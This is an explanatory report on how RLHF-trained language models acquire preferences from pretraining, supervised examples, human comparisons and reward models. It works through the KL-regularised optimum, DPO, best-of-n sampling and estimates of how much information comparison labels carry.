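# Where the preferences of RLHF-trained language models come from: human comparisons, the reward model or pretraining

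## What are the stages of RLHF, and where can a preference enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games and later used it to train models that summarise text. In 2022 OpenAI used it to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into an assistant. The method is appealing because people can tell a better answer from a worse one fairly easily, even though it is very hard to write down a formula for a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an introductory book, traces the method's ideas to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

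Models trained with RLHF tend to favour some answers, stances on contested questions and tasks over others. This report calls such a tendency a preference when it is stable, without implying that the model wants anything. Before receiving any human feedback, the model processes an enormous amount of text and learns to imitate thousands of example answers. In the classic recipe, the feedback then reaches it only through a second network, the reward model, which predicts what the people who gave the feedback would prefer. A given preference could have begun in the text, the example answers, the human feedback or the reward model.

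### One question through the pipeline

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" to illustrate how a model's stances shift during training.

In pretraining, the network processes a very large amount of text and adjusts its weights to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). This produces the pretrained model, or base model. Given the immigration question, the base model continues the text, perhaps with an answer, more questions of the same kind, or an argument like those in a comments section. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" after each question to steer base models towards answering. In their example, the base model's answer is neutral and the finished model's answer supports immigration, so something in the training between the two changed it. All the training after pretraining is called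 post-training.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3, and its recipe remains the standard illustration of RLHF. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers by raising the probability of each answer given its prompt. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write such answers, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. If a contractor answers the immigration question by laying out considerations on both sides, the model becomes more likely to do the same on that question and similar ones. A preference about how an assistant should handle political questions can therefore enter the model before anyone has compared any answers.

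In the next stage, contractors produce the comparison data by ranking several answers that the SFT model generates for a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt, and did this for about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book, that the "chosen" answer is often not correct, only better than the alternatives shown. Some early projects let judges mark how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale, but reduced the mark to a binary label before training. Contractors also cannot favour an answer they are never shown, and the answers mostly come from the model in training, so pretraining and the example answers have already shaped what they get to choose between.

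The rankings then have to become a number. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, and fitting it requires a rule that links scores to judgments. Developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired contests such as matches between teams. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

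P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives the two-sided answer on immigration a score of 1.8 and an answer that argues for open borders a score of 0.6. The formula turns the difference of 1.2 into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or about 0.77, so the reward model predicts that a contractor will pick the two-sided answer about 77 times in 100. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. It is about 0.26 if the contractor picked the two-sided answer and about 1.46 if the contractor picked the other. Training on the second choice pushes the two scores together, and enough judgments like it eventually reverse their order. Only the difference between scores matters, so 101.8 and 100.6 would give the same probability. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all the scores so that the contractors'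 own example answers averaged zero.

RLHF makes a strong assumption when it reduces people's judgments to one score. The justification goes back to a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that a single utility function can represent preferences if they obey a few axioms, such as transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, essentially none of the axioms hold in RLHF. People's preferences drift while they label, and depend on context and framing. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) therefore treats the reward model as a target for optimisation rather than an accurate picture of human values. It also notes that developers have rarely released or rigorously evaluated their reward models, although reward modelling is the step where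 values enter the system.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards answers that score well. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage had no human labels. The model may well be rewarded for an answer on immigration even if no contractor ever judged an answer on that subject, and the score then depends on how the reward model generalises from other subjects. A KL penalty also discourages the model from moving away from the reference model (here the SFT model), so the outcome is a compromise between the reward and the starting point.

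The reward model is itself a language model. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs by removing the final layer of an SFT model, which produces words, and training the network to output a single number instead. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this construction as common practice. Pretraining therefore enters the pipeline through both the model that gives the answers and the model that scores them. The two can differ in size. OpenAI used reward models of 6 billion parameters to train assistants of up to 175 billion. For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed ordinary next-token training on pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage, to stop the model from getting worse at standard language tests.

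Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular variant, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be written in terms of the model itself. It equals the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the model and under the reference model, multiplied by a constant β that sets the strength of the KL penalty, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term takes a great deal of computation, but it cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can then apply the resulting loss directly to the comparisons. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model's implicit reward currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. In DPO, the comparisons therefore act on the model directly, and pretraining enters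 through the reference model and the starting weights.

RLHF now often uses AI judgments in place of human ones. Good human comparisons are expensive and slow to collect, and Lambert reports that many teams new to the method use AI judges or ready-made reward models instead. How the latest models balance human and AI judgments is not public. UltraFeedback, one of the datasets academic studies use most, is synthetic. When an AI model does the judging, the comparisons reflect whatever shaped that model, including its pretraining and post-training, along with any written instructions people gave it.

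### Three things that go by the name of preference

Studies of where preferences come from measure different things, and their results can look contradictory when they are only answers to different questions.

Some studies measure the stance a model's answers take. Bhatia and colleagues asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, sampled five answers to every question, and used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. They averaged these estimates over each topic's questions and called the result the model's value on that topic. Two authors checked 100 of the classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

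Other researchers offer a model two tasks and record which one it takes. This gives some evidence of what the model does when it has options, which may not match the stances in its answers. A model could write balanced answers about immigration and still consistently choose other tasks over writing them.

A third kind of study examines how a reward model ranks possible answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produces a complete ranking without sampling. But in the classic pipeline, the reward model is a separate network from the assistant that talks to users. Its ranking shows which way reinforcement learning will push the assistant, though the KL penalty and the limits of training may keep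 the assistant from going all the way.

### What it means for a preference to originate somewhere

Saying that a preference originates in one component of the pipeline is a claim about what would happen if we replaced that component and kept the rest fixed. If the preference changes, the component made a difference, and if it remains, it more likely originates elsewhere.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran this test on cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of example answers, Tulu-2 and Flan, and trained all four combinations. They used three random seeds for each combination to avoid mistaking chance variation in training for an effect of the data. If the biases came from the example answers, models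 trained on the same examples should show similar patterns across the 32 biases, and if they came from pretraining, models built from the same pretrained model should. The patterns mostly followed the pretrained model. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no structure, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by example answers scored 0.028. Grouping by pretrained model clearly fits better, but 0.104 is still a loose fit, and the two pretrained models differ in architecture as well as pretraining text.

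Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, applied the test to honesty and kindness. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and used the answers to estimate how much weight each model gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained all eight combinations of two starting models (from the Qwen and Llama families), two feedback datasets and two algorithms (DPO and PPO). The starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm. Two features of the design weaken that conclusion. The developers had already instruction-tuned both starting models, so swapping them changed more than pretraining. And all the PPO runs used the same ready-made reward model, so changing the dataset in those runs changed the example answers but not the reward model.

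The test can also be run on the reward model alone. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models from the same developer, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Both were trained on the same preference data, so the human comparisons cannot explain the difference.

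A swap reveals an effect only if the replacement differs in the relevant respect. Bhatia and colleagues found that the chosen and rejected answers in standard comparison datasets take nearly the same stances, and that training on them has little effect on a model's stances. When they built a synthetic dataset with a clear contrast, the same kind of training could shift the model's stances. A null result with ordinary data is therefore weak evidence about what comparisons can do. The effects also don't have to add up to 100%. If a set of comparisons changes one pretrained model a great deal and another hardly at all, no single figure can describe the share of a preference that comes from pretraining.

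A component can also affect the assistant's preferences without adding any of its own. Swapping one reward model for another will probably change those preferences, since PPO tries to increase the reward model's score. But whatever preferences the reward model has came from the comparisons, the pretrained weights it started with, and accidents of fitting. It is largely a channel, which passes information on and may distort it, rather than a source, where information first enters. Telling the two apart requires repeating the test a step further back, first changing the comparisons while keeping the reward model's base, then changing the base while keeping the comparisons. In the case of "Love" and "Freedom", the base changed, so the reward models were channels for a difference that already existed between Gemma and Llama.

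Preferences can also enter through the example answers a model is trained on. Bhatia and colleagues trained models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and the models became noticeably more neutral on immigration. They think this is likely because the chatbot was GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model known for neutral, refusal-style replies. A developer who trains on WildChat can trace the neutrality to the dataset, but explaining why language models in general hedge on politics requires looking at how OpenAI trained GPT-3.5.

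Two further accounts explain preferences by selection, in which training keeps or strengthens some existing possibilities over others. On one account, a pretrained model can already simulate many characters, or personas, and post-training picks one, whose preferences become the assistant's. On the other, reinforcement learning keeps whatever behaviour scores well, so the model ends up with the preferences that earned reward.

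## How does the training objective combine the starting model with the reward?

The best compromise between a high reward and a low KL penalty has an exact formula. Real training only approaches this optimum, but the formula shows how much of a starting model's preference can remain after training and how much reward it takes to reverse it.

### The formula for the optimum

Fix a prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y, p_ref(y) for the reference model's probability, and r(y) for the answer's reward. Training tries to maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence:

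Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / p_ref(y)]

The second sum is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities over the answers the trained model gives. It is zero only when both models give every answer the same probability. All logarithms are natural.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains a short proof of what maximises this expression. Since r(y) equals β log e^(r(y)/β), the two sums merge into one:

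−β Σ p(y) log [p(y) / (p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β))]

The terms p_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a proper probability distribution, p*. The objective then becomes

β log Z − β KL(p, p*)

Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence never falls below zero, so the objective is highest when p equals p*:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In the ideal trained model, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Physicists call this the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by solving the formula for the reward, r(y), which yields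 the implicit reward.

Papers define β differently. In this report, a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. Christian and colleagues multiply the reward by β instead of dividing by it, so in their formulas a larger β lets the model move further from the reference model. With β as defined here, only the ratio of reward to β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A reported β of 0.1 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

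### Adding up preferences

The formula becomes simpler for the odds between two answers, A and B, because Z cancels:

log [p*(A) / p*(B)] = log [p_ref(A) / p_ref(B)] + [r(A) − r(B)] / β

The trained model's preference between two responses, expressed as log-odds, equals the starting model's preference plus the difference in reward divided by β.

Suppose a user asks "Tea or coffee?" and the reference model answers coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%. Its log-odds for coffee are log 9, or about 2.2. The reward model scores tea higher by 1, which under the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people pick tea in 73% of comparisons. Training lowers the log-odds for coffee by this difference divided by β. At β = 1 they fall to 1.2, and the trained model still answers coffee about 77% of the time. At β = 0.2 they fall by 5, to −2.8, and the model answers coffee only about 6% of the time. With the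 same starting model and the same feedback, the developer's choice of β determines which drink the assistant prefers.

At β = 1, then, people mostly choose tea, but the trained model mostly recommends coffee. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this an algorithmic bias and note that it remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The trained model matches people's choices in general only if β is 1 and the reference model has no preference between the answers. With the 90% preference for coffee, a β of about 0.31 would give the correct 73% for tea, but it would give the wrong percentage for any other reward difference. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the reference model favors one answer so strongly that the feedback has almost no effect. If it started at 99% coffee,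 the trained model at β = 1 would still answer coffee about 97% of the time.

Xiao and colleagues looked for such lopsidedness in Meta's Llama-2-7B by generating two answers to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. The reference model very often gave one answer nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's predictions were much more even. They suspect that length explains part of this, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a longer answer is usually far less likely than a shorter one. This makes the result hard to interpret as evidence about opinions, because two texts that take the same stance can differ enormously in probability just because one is longer.

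A stance on immigration covers a huge number of possible texts, and summing the formula over all of them gives a similar rule. The trained model's log-odds between two stances equal the starting log-odds plus the logarithm of a ratio: the average of e^(r(y)/β) over the reference model's answers on one side, divided by the same average on the other. The best-scoring answers dominate these averages. Suppose the reference model takes two stances equally often. Every answer on one side scores 1, while half the answers on the other side score 0 and half score 2. The average reward is the same, yet at β = 0.2 the optimum makes the uneven side about 74 times as likely. If a base model occasionally argues one side brilliantly, training it with a reward model that scores only writing quality could therefore make it favour that side.

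When the reward model gives two answers the same score, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever the value of β. If the reward model has learned nothing about tea and coffee from people's feedback, a starting model's 90% preference for coffee over tea stays at 90%. *SAGE* (2026) describes the same property as a drawback in training models to reason, because a rare but correct solution earns the same reward as a common one and so remains rare relative to it.

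An answer that starts at zero probability stays at zero, because no finite reward factor can lift it. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros don't normally arise, but very small probabilities do. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance starts at log-odds of −13.8 against everything else and needs a reward advantage of about 13.8β to reach even odds. At β = 1, an advantage that large means the reward model predicts that people would choose the answer about a million times for every time they reject it. At β = 0.2, the required advantage is only 2.8, which corresponds to winning about 94% of comparisons. With a weak penalty, rewards of a believable size can therefore make a very rare answer common at the optimum, though training may never find that answer.

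### Reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference model is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for an answer, and the optimum is the posterior. In the coffee example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 for coffee. At β = 1, the reward favors tea by a factor of 2.7, which lowers the odds for coffee to about 3.3 to 1. At β = 0.2, the factor is 148, which makes the odds about 16 to 1 for tea.

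Their derivation gives the analogy a precise meaning in some cases. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, training to the optimum at β = 1 produces exactly the original model's distribution of texts, conditional on their being inoffensive. A developer could get the same distribution without this training by generating texts from the original model and discarding each with a probability equal to its chance of being offensive.

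Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to explain why RLHF needs the KL penalty. If training maximised only the reward, the best model would put all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scored only slightly higher than the others. Xiao and colleagues give an example in which people are split 51% to 49% between two answers, and training without the penalty would produce a model that always gives the first. The penalty prevents this by preserving the variety of the starting model.

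Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with keeping a model fluent and varied, while Xiao and colleagues see it as the source of a bias. They agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the starting model's distribution should be preserved. The answer is probably different for its grammar and for its opinions, but the KL penalty discourages changes to both. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing it with a term that encourages variety without favouring the starting model's choices. Used alone, that term does not reliably produce natural language, so their practical version still relies on the starting model to determine which answers count as normal text. This version reduced a measure of mismatch between model and reward model by 29% for Llama-2-7B and by 41% for the smaller OPT-1.3B.

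The Bayesian reading has limits, some of which Korbak and colleagues state. It doesn't explain why the average reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training, a pattern found in an earlier study, and it offers little guidance on choosing β. It is also only an analogy for tastes, because nobody discovers how strongly people's liking for tea should count against the model's habit of answering "coffee".

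### Selection without training

Best-of-n sampling selects answers by reward without changing the model's weights. The reference model generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Since every candidate comes from the reference model, this shows what selection alone can do.

The KL divergence between the selected answers and the reference model is at most log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 16, this is about 1.84 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), or 2.65 bits, which means the selected answers are on geometric average at most about six times as likely as they were under the reference model. Many earlier papers treated the formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound and that the true value can be much lower. For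 example, if a model has just two equally likely answers, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

In the coffee example, the probability that sixteen samples contain at least one "tea" is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Best-of-n selects tea whenever it appears, so coffee falls from 90% to about 19%. It would fall just as far if tea scored higher by 0.01 instead of 1, because best-of-n uses only the ranking. For a one-in-a-million answer, sixteen samples raise the chance to at most sixteen in a million, however high its reward. Strong selection by reward can therefore reverse a preference of 90% to 10% but leave behaviour that the starting model hardly ever produces very rare.

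### Where real training departs from the formula

DPO and PPO have the same theoretical optimum but can produce different models in practice. The DPO loss depends only on answers in the comparison dataset. Suppose the comparisons are between tea and coffee and never mention cocoa. A model that answers tea 60%, coffee 30% and cocoa 10% of the time has the same DPO loss as one that answers tea 6%, coffee 3% and cocoa 91%, because the loss depends only on the ratio of tea to coffee. PPO samples answers from the model as it trains, so once the model starts answering cocoa, the KL penalty applies to those answers too.

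Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) formalised this difference in *The Importance of Online Data* as a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the compared answers represent those a trained model might give. In their analysis, the reference model supplies the compared answers. DPO is guaranteed to approach the optimum only under global coverage, which requires the reference model to give every possible answer a probability above some floor. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs the reference model to cover only the answers of models within a limited KL distance of it. Without global coverage, DPO can produce a preference for cocoa that comes from how the network happened to generalise rather than from the comparisons or the starting model.

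PPO has a different problem, which is that developers commonly run it for only a few passes over the prompts, and training can be slow. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that training is slow when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the starting model is likely to produce, so that the reward has low variance across samples from that model. If the starting model answers coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, and their rewards differ by 1, the variance is 0.09. If tea were a one-in-a-million answer, the variance would be about one in a million, and the model would have almost nothing to learn from in a typical batch of samples.

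Razin and colleagues tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, using an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. One reward model they built ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them very similar scores. It improved the assistant more slowly than reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the assistant's own answers correctly but spread their scores more widely. Across the reward models, the variance of the scores at the start of training had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward after one pass. When they trained several starting models with four public reward models, the best reward model depended on the starting model.

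β also has less effect when training stops early. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a force that pulls the model's log-odds back towards the reference model and grows with the distance between them. At the start of training that distance is zero, so only the reward moves the model. The penalty starts to matter once the model has moved some way from the reference. This fits a remark in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model reaches a given KL distance.

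In the two-answer case, a run that ends before reaching the optimum keeps more of the starting preference than the formula predicts. This may be part of why Bhatia and colleagues saw little change in models' stances from PPO. But training can also remove variety that the formula predicts would remain. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers networks that cannot represent the optimal distribution exactly. When β is small, training such networks tends towards a handful of high-scoring outputs.

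### Can the reward model add anything of its own?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) starts from a reason to doubt that the reward model is an independent source of preferences, even though the reward appears separately from the starting model in the formula. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, holds that processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. People's preferences produce the comparisons used to train the reward model. Scoring a million new answers with that model adds no human judgments, so the scores can contain at most the information about people's preferences that was in the comparisons.

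They also proved that fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same result as training on the comparisons directly, provided that the assistant and the reward model can represent equivalent sets of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, training with a reward model did better. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise posts, using the same data, starting checkpoint and optimiser throughout. In one version, they applied DPO directly to the human comparisons. In the other, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the model, ranked them with a reward model, and applied DPO to the best and worst. The second version won more often when GPT-4o judged the summaries, by a fairly constant 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data.

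Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. The network needs fewer examples to learn the simpler task, so a limited set of comparisons yields a fairly good judge. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among models that are optimal for some simple judge. Several results fit this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the assistant picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging them isn't very demanding. When the task was to write a two-word summary, which is hardly more complex than judging one, reinforcement learning's advantage shrank to about 1 percentage point. The advantage also vanished when the score measured word overlap with a reference summary, since a judge that has the reference summary already has the text to write. These tests cover one kind of task and one family of small models,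 and Swamy and colleagues describe their hypothesis as the one they failed to refute.

A reward model can strongly affect the assistant's preferences without adding information, because a finite set of comparisons fits many rules for scoring answers. If training favours simple rules, the assistant may acquire a cruder preference than the people who made the comparisons had, such as preferring confident answers when they preferred accurate ones.

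The inequality limits only how much information about people's judgments the reward model can get from the comparisons. The reward model also carries information from its pretraining, as the "Love" and "Freedom" reward models showed, and the comparisons don't limit that. In the experiments on summaries, the assistant and the reward model started from the same checkpoint, so the reward model brought no pretraining that the assistant lacked. But if a developer trains a Llama-based assistant with a Gemma-based reward model, the scores can pass on something from Gemma's pretraining that was in neither the human comparisons nor the assistant.

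### Why the sum does not give shares

Although the log-odds add up, a preference can't always be meaningfully divided into a percentage from the starting model and a percentage from the reward, because the two contributions can have opposite signs. In the coffee example at β = 1, the starting model contributes 2.2 and the reward −1, for a total of 1.2, so the starting model's share would be 184%.

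Comparing whole training pipelines raises a further problem. Imagine two base models, P and Q, and two comparison datasets, with the finished assistants taking some stance at the following invented rates:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model P | 20% | 30% |
| Base model Q | 40% | 80% |

Moving from base model P with dataset 1 to base model Q with dataset 2 raises the rate by 60 points. If the base model changes first, it accounts for 20 points and the data for 40. If the data change first, they account for 10 points and the base model for 50. The base model's share is therefore a third or five-sixths, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders gives 58%, but this is an accounting convention and doesn't predict the result of any swap.

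Switching to log-odds removes only part of the discrepancy. Dataset 2 raises P's log-odds by 0.54. The same increase would take Q from 40% to about 53%, well short of 80%. The rest is a real interaction, meaning that the same comparisons shift Q more than P. This could happen if the reward model is also built on Q and learns something different from the same data. Q might also write better answers in favour of the stance, which would then score higher, or produce such answers often enough for a short training run to reinforce them. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to train assistants from P and Q with the same reward model, then keep the assistant's base fixed and change the reward model's base.

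## How much information do human comparisons carry, and about what?

Human comparisons limit what a reward model can learn about people's preferences, and we can roughly estimate how much information they contain with simple arithmetic.

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so its label carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. Disagreement between judges lowers that. To estimate by how much from the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, suppose that every pair of answers has a common label, that each judge gives it with probability a, and that judges err independently. Two judges then agree when both give the common label or both miss it:

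a² + (1 − a)² = 0.73

The solution is a ≈ 0.84. Subtracting the uncertainty that remains from one bit gives the information in a label:

1 + 0.839 log₂ 0.839 + 0.161 log₂ 0.161 ≈ 0.36

At 0.36 bit each, 100,000 labels carry about 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, which is less than two pages of plain text.

The estimate assumes that all pairs are equally hard and that comparisons are independent, but comparisons taken from the same ranking are not independent. A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 pairs, but nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders, so the ranking carries at most 18.5 bits. Even if InstructGPT's contractors had ranked nine answers without error for all 33,000 prompts, their rankings would have contained only about 76 kilobytes of information.

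The compared answers contain far more information than the labels. If each token carries one bit on average, two 200-token answers carry 400 bits, about 1,100 times as much as the label. In the classic pipeline, the SFT model wrote those answers, so they contain little that is new to it. But training on comparisons between other models' answers also exposes the model to much text that the judges did not write.

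A few bits can still have a large effect. One bit is enough to specify whether an assistant should take sides on political questions, if training generalises it.

### How often judges agree

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) provides a check on the assumption of independent errors. Hired labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three labels raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Independent errors would have raised it to 78%. If the pairs had instead been a mixture of obvious cases and pure toss-ups, taking a majority would not have helped, so a common label seems to exist, at least for summaries. Agreement between researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, which corresponds to between 0.23 and 0.49 bit per label.

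Other projects report similar agreement. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of contractors, who produced no training data and took no screening test, and found that they agreed with one another slightly more than the first group did. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and agreed more about law than about the arts. *TaP* (2025) reports unusually high agreement on 300 pairs of answers. People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and often reversed their earlier choices. The last column below shows the result of applying the same formula to each figure.

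| Judges | Agreement | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, three days apart | 68% | 0.28 |
| Experts comparing research reports | 71% | 0.34 |
| Labelers comparing summaries | 72% | 0.35 |
| InstructGPT's training contractors | 73% | 0.36 |
| InstructGPT's second group | 77% | 0.44 |
| Judges in *TaP* | almost 80% | 0.49 |

The study of research reports treats its 71% agreement rate between experts as a practical upper bound on how accurately a model can predict the labels. If the experts' errors are independent, the bound is higher, because a model that always gave the majority label would match an individual expert about 83% of the time.

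Many disagreements concern pairs that at least one judge finds about equal. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the disagreements between five annotators were between a tie and a definite choice. When both annotators picked a side, they agreed roughly 84% of the time, which corresponds to 0.57 bit. Participants in the repeat test chose the same side again 74% of the time if their first preference had been strong and 59% if it had been slight. A dataset that records only the winner of a forced choice gives strong and slight preferences the same weight.

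The estimate counts all disagreement as error, which is probably wrong. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced most disagreements in the datasets they studied to causes such as vague tasks and differences in response style. Labels from a judge who dislikes bullet points carry information about that judge's taste, which a single reward score for everyone can't represent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, therefore separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation.

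### What noise does to the reward

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tested how much reward models depend on clean labels. They trained models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets after reversing a random 30% of the labels. By the estimate above, this cuts the information in a label from 0.36 bit to about 0.05, but the reward models still kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up, since a model with a peak accuracy of 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. Still, the higher figures suggest that the comparisons repeat a fairly simple pattern many times. On a general benchmark, 10,000 comparisons were often enough, and adding more sometimes made the results worse.

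The noise did shrink the differences in reward. As Shen and colleagues reversed more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. In the earlier example, people pick tea over coffee in 73% of comparisons, and tea scores higher by 1. With 30% of the labels reversed, tea wins only 59% of comparisons and its advantage in score falls to 0.37. The reward model still ranks the drinks correctly, but at β = 0.2, an assistant that started at 90% coffee ends at about 58% instead of 6%. Noisy comparisons therefore leave more of the starting model's preferences in place, unless the developer lowers β to compensate.

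### What separates chosen answers from rejected ones

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to audit comparison data without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted the two answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds its input from a few active components, then learned 32 recurring kinds of difference in each dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model described each difference in words, such as "uses emojis", and the researchers kept only the descriptions that also fitted other pairs. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

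They applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. The 32 differences predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A short list of describable differences therefore accounts for about two-thirds of a reward model's advantage over guessing.

Across the datasets, people preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. In Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points had a win rate 48 percentage points lower, while answers with an optimistic framing had one 12 points higher. On LMArena, where visitors vote between two chatbots, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 points higher. These are correlations and may not reflect the judges' reasons, but a reward model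 can learn from them either way.

Style matters less in some datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had people around the world talk to 21 language models, often about contested subjects, and rate the answers. Formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variance in the ratings. This may be partly because the researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left less room for differences in length and layout.

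Comparisons can also seem to reflect annotators' values when they reflect something else. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability won 34 percentage points less often, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability mostly seemed irrelevant to what the user had asked. A reward model trained on these labels could learn to penalise mentions of sustainability even where they are relevant. The assistant would then have a preference that few of the annotators shared.

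Some labels clearly do carry values, particularly about refusing requests. Annotators of HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants, preferred answers that refused violent or illegal requests. LMArena's visitors had the opposite preference. A refusal counted 31 points against an answer, often when the competing answer supplied toxic content. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels, which carry one bit each, on the 1,000 LMArena comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly. The resulting reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46%, with no measurable loss in its other abilities.

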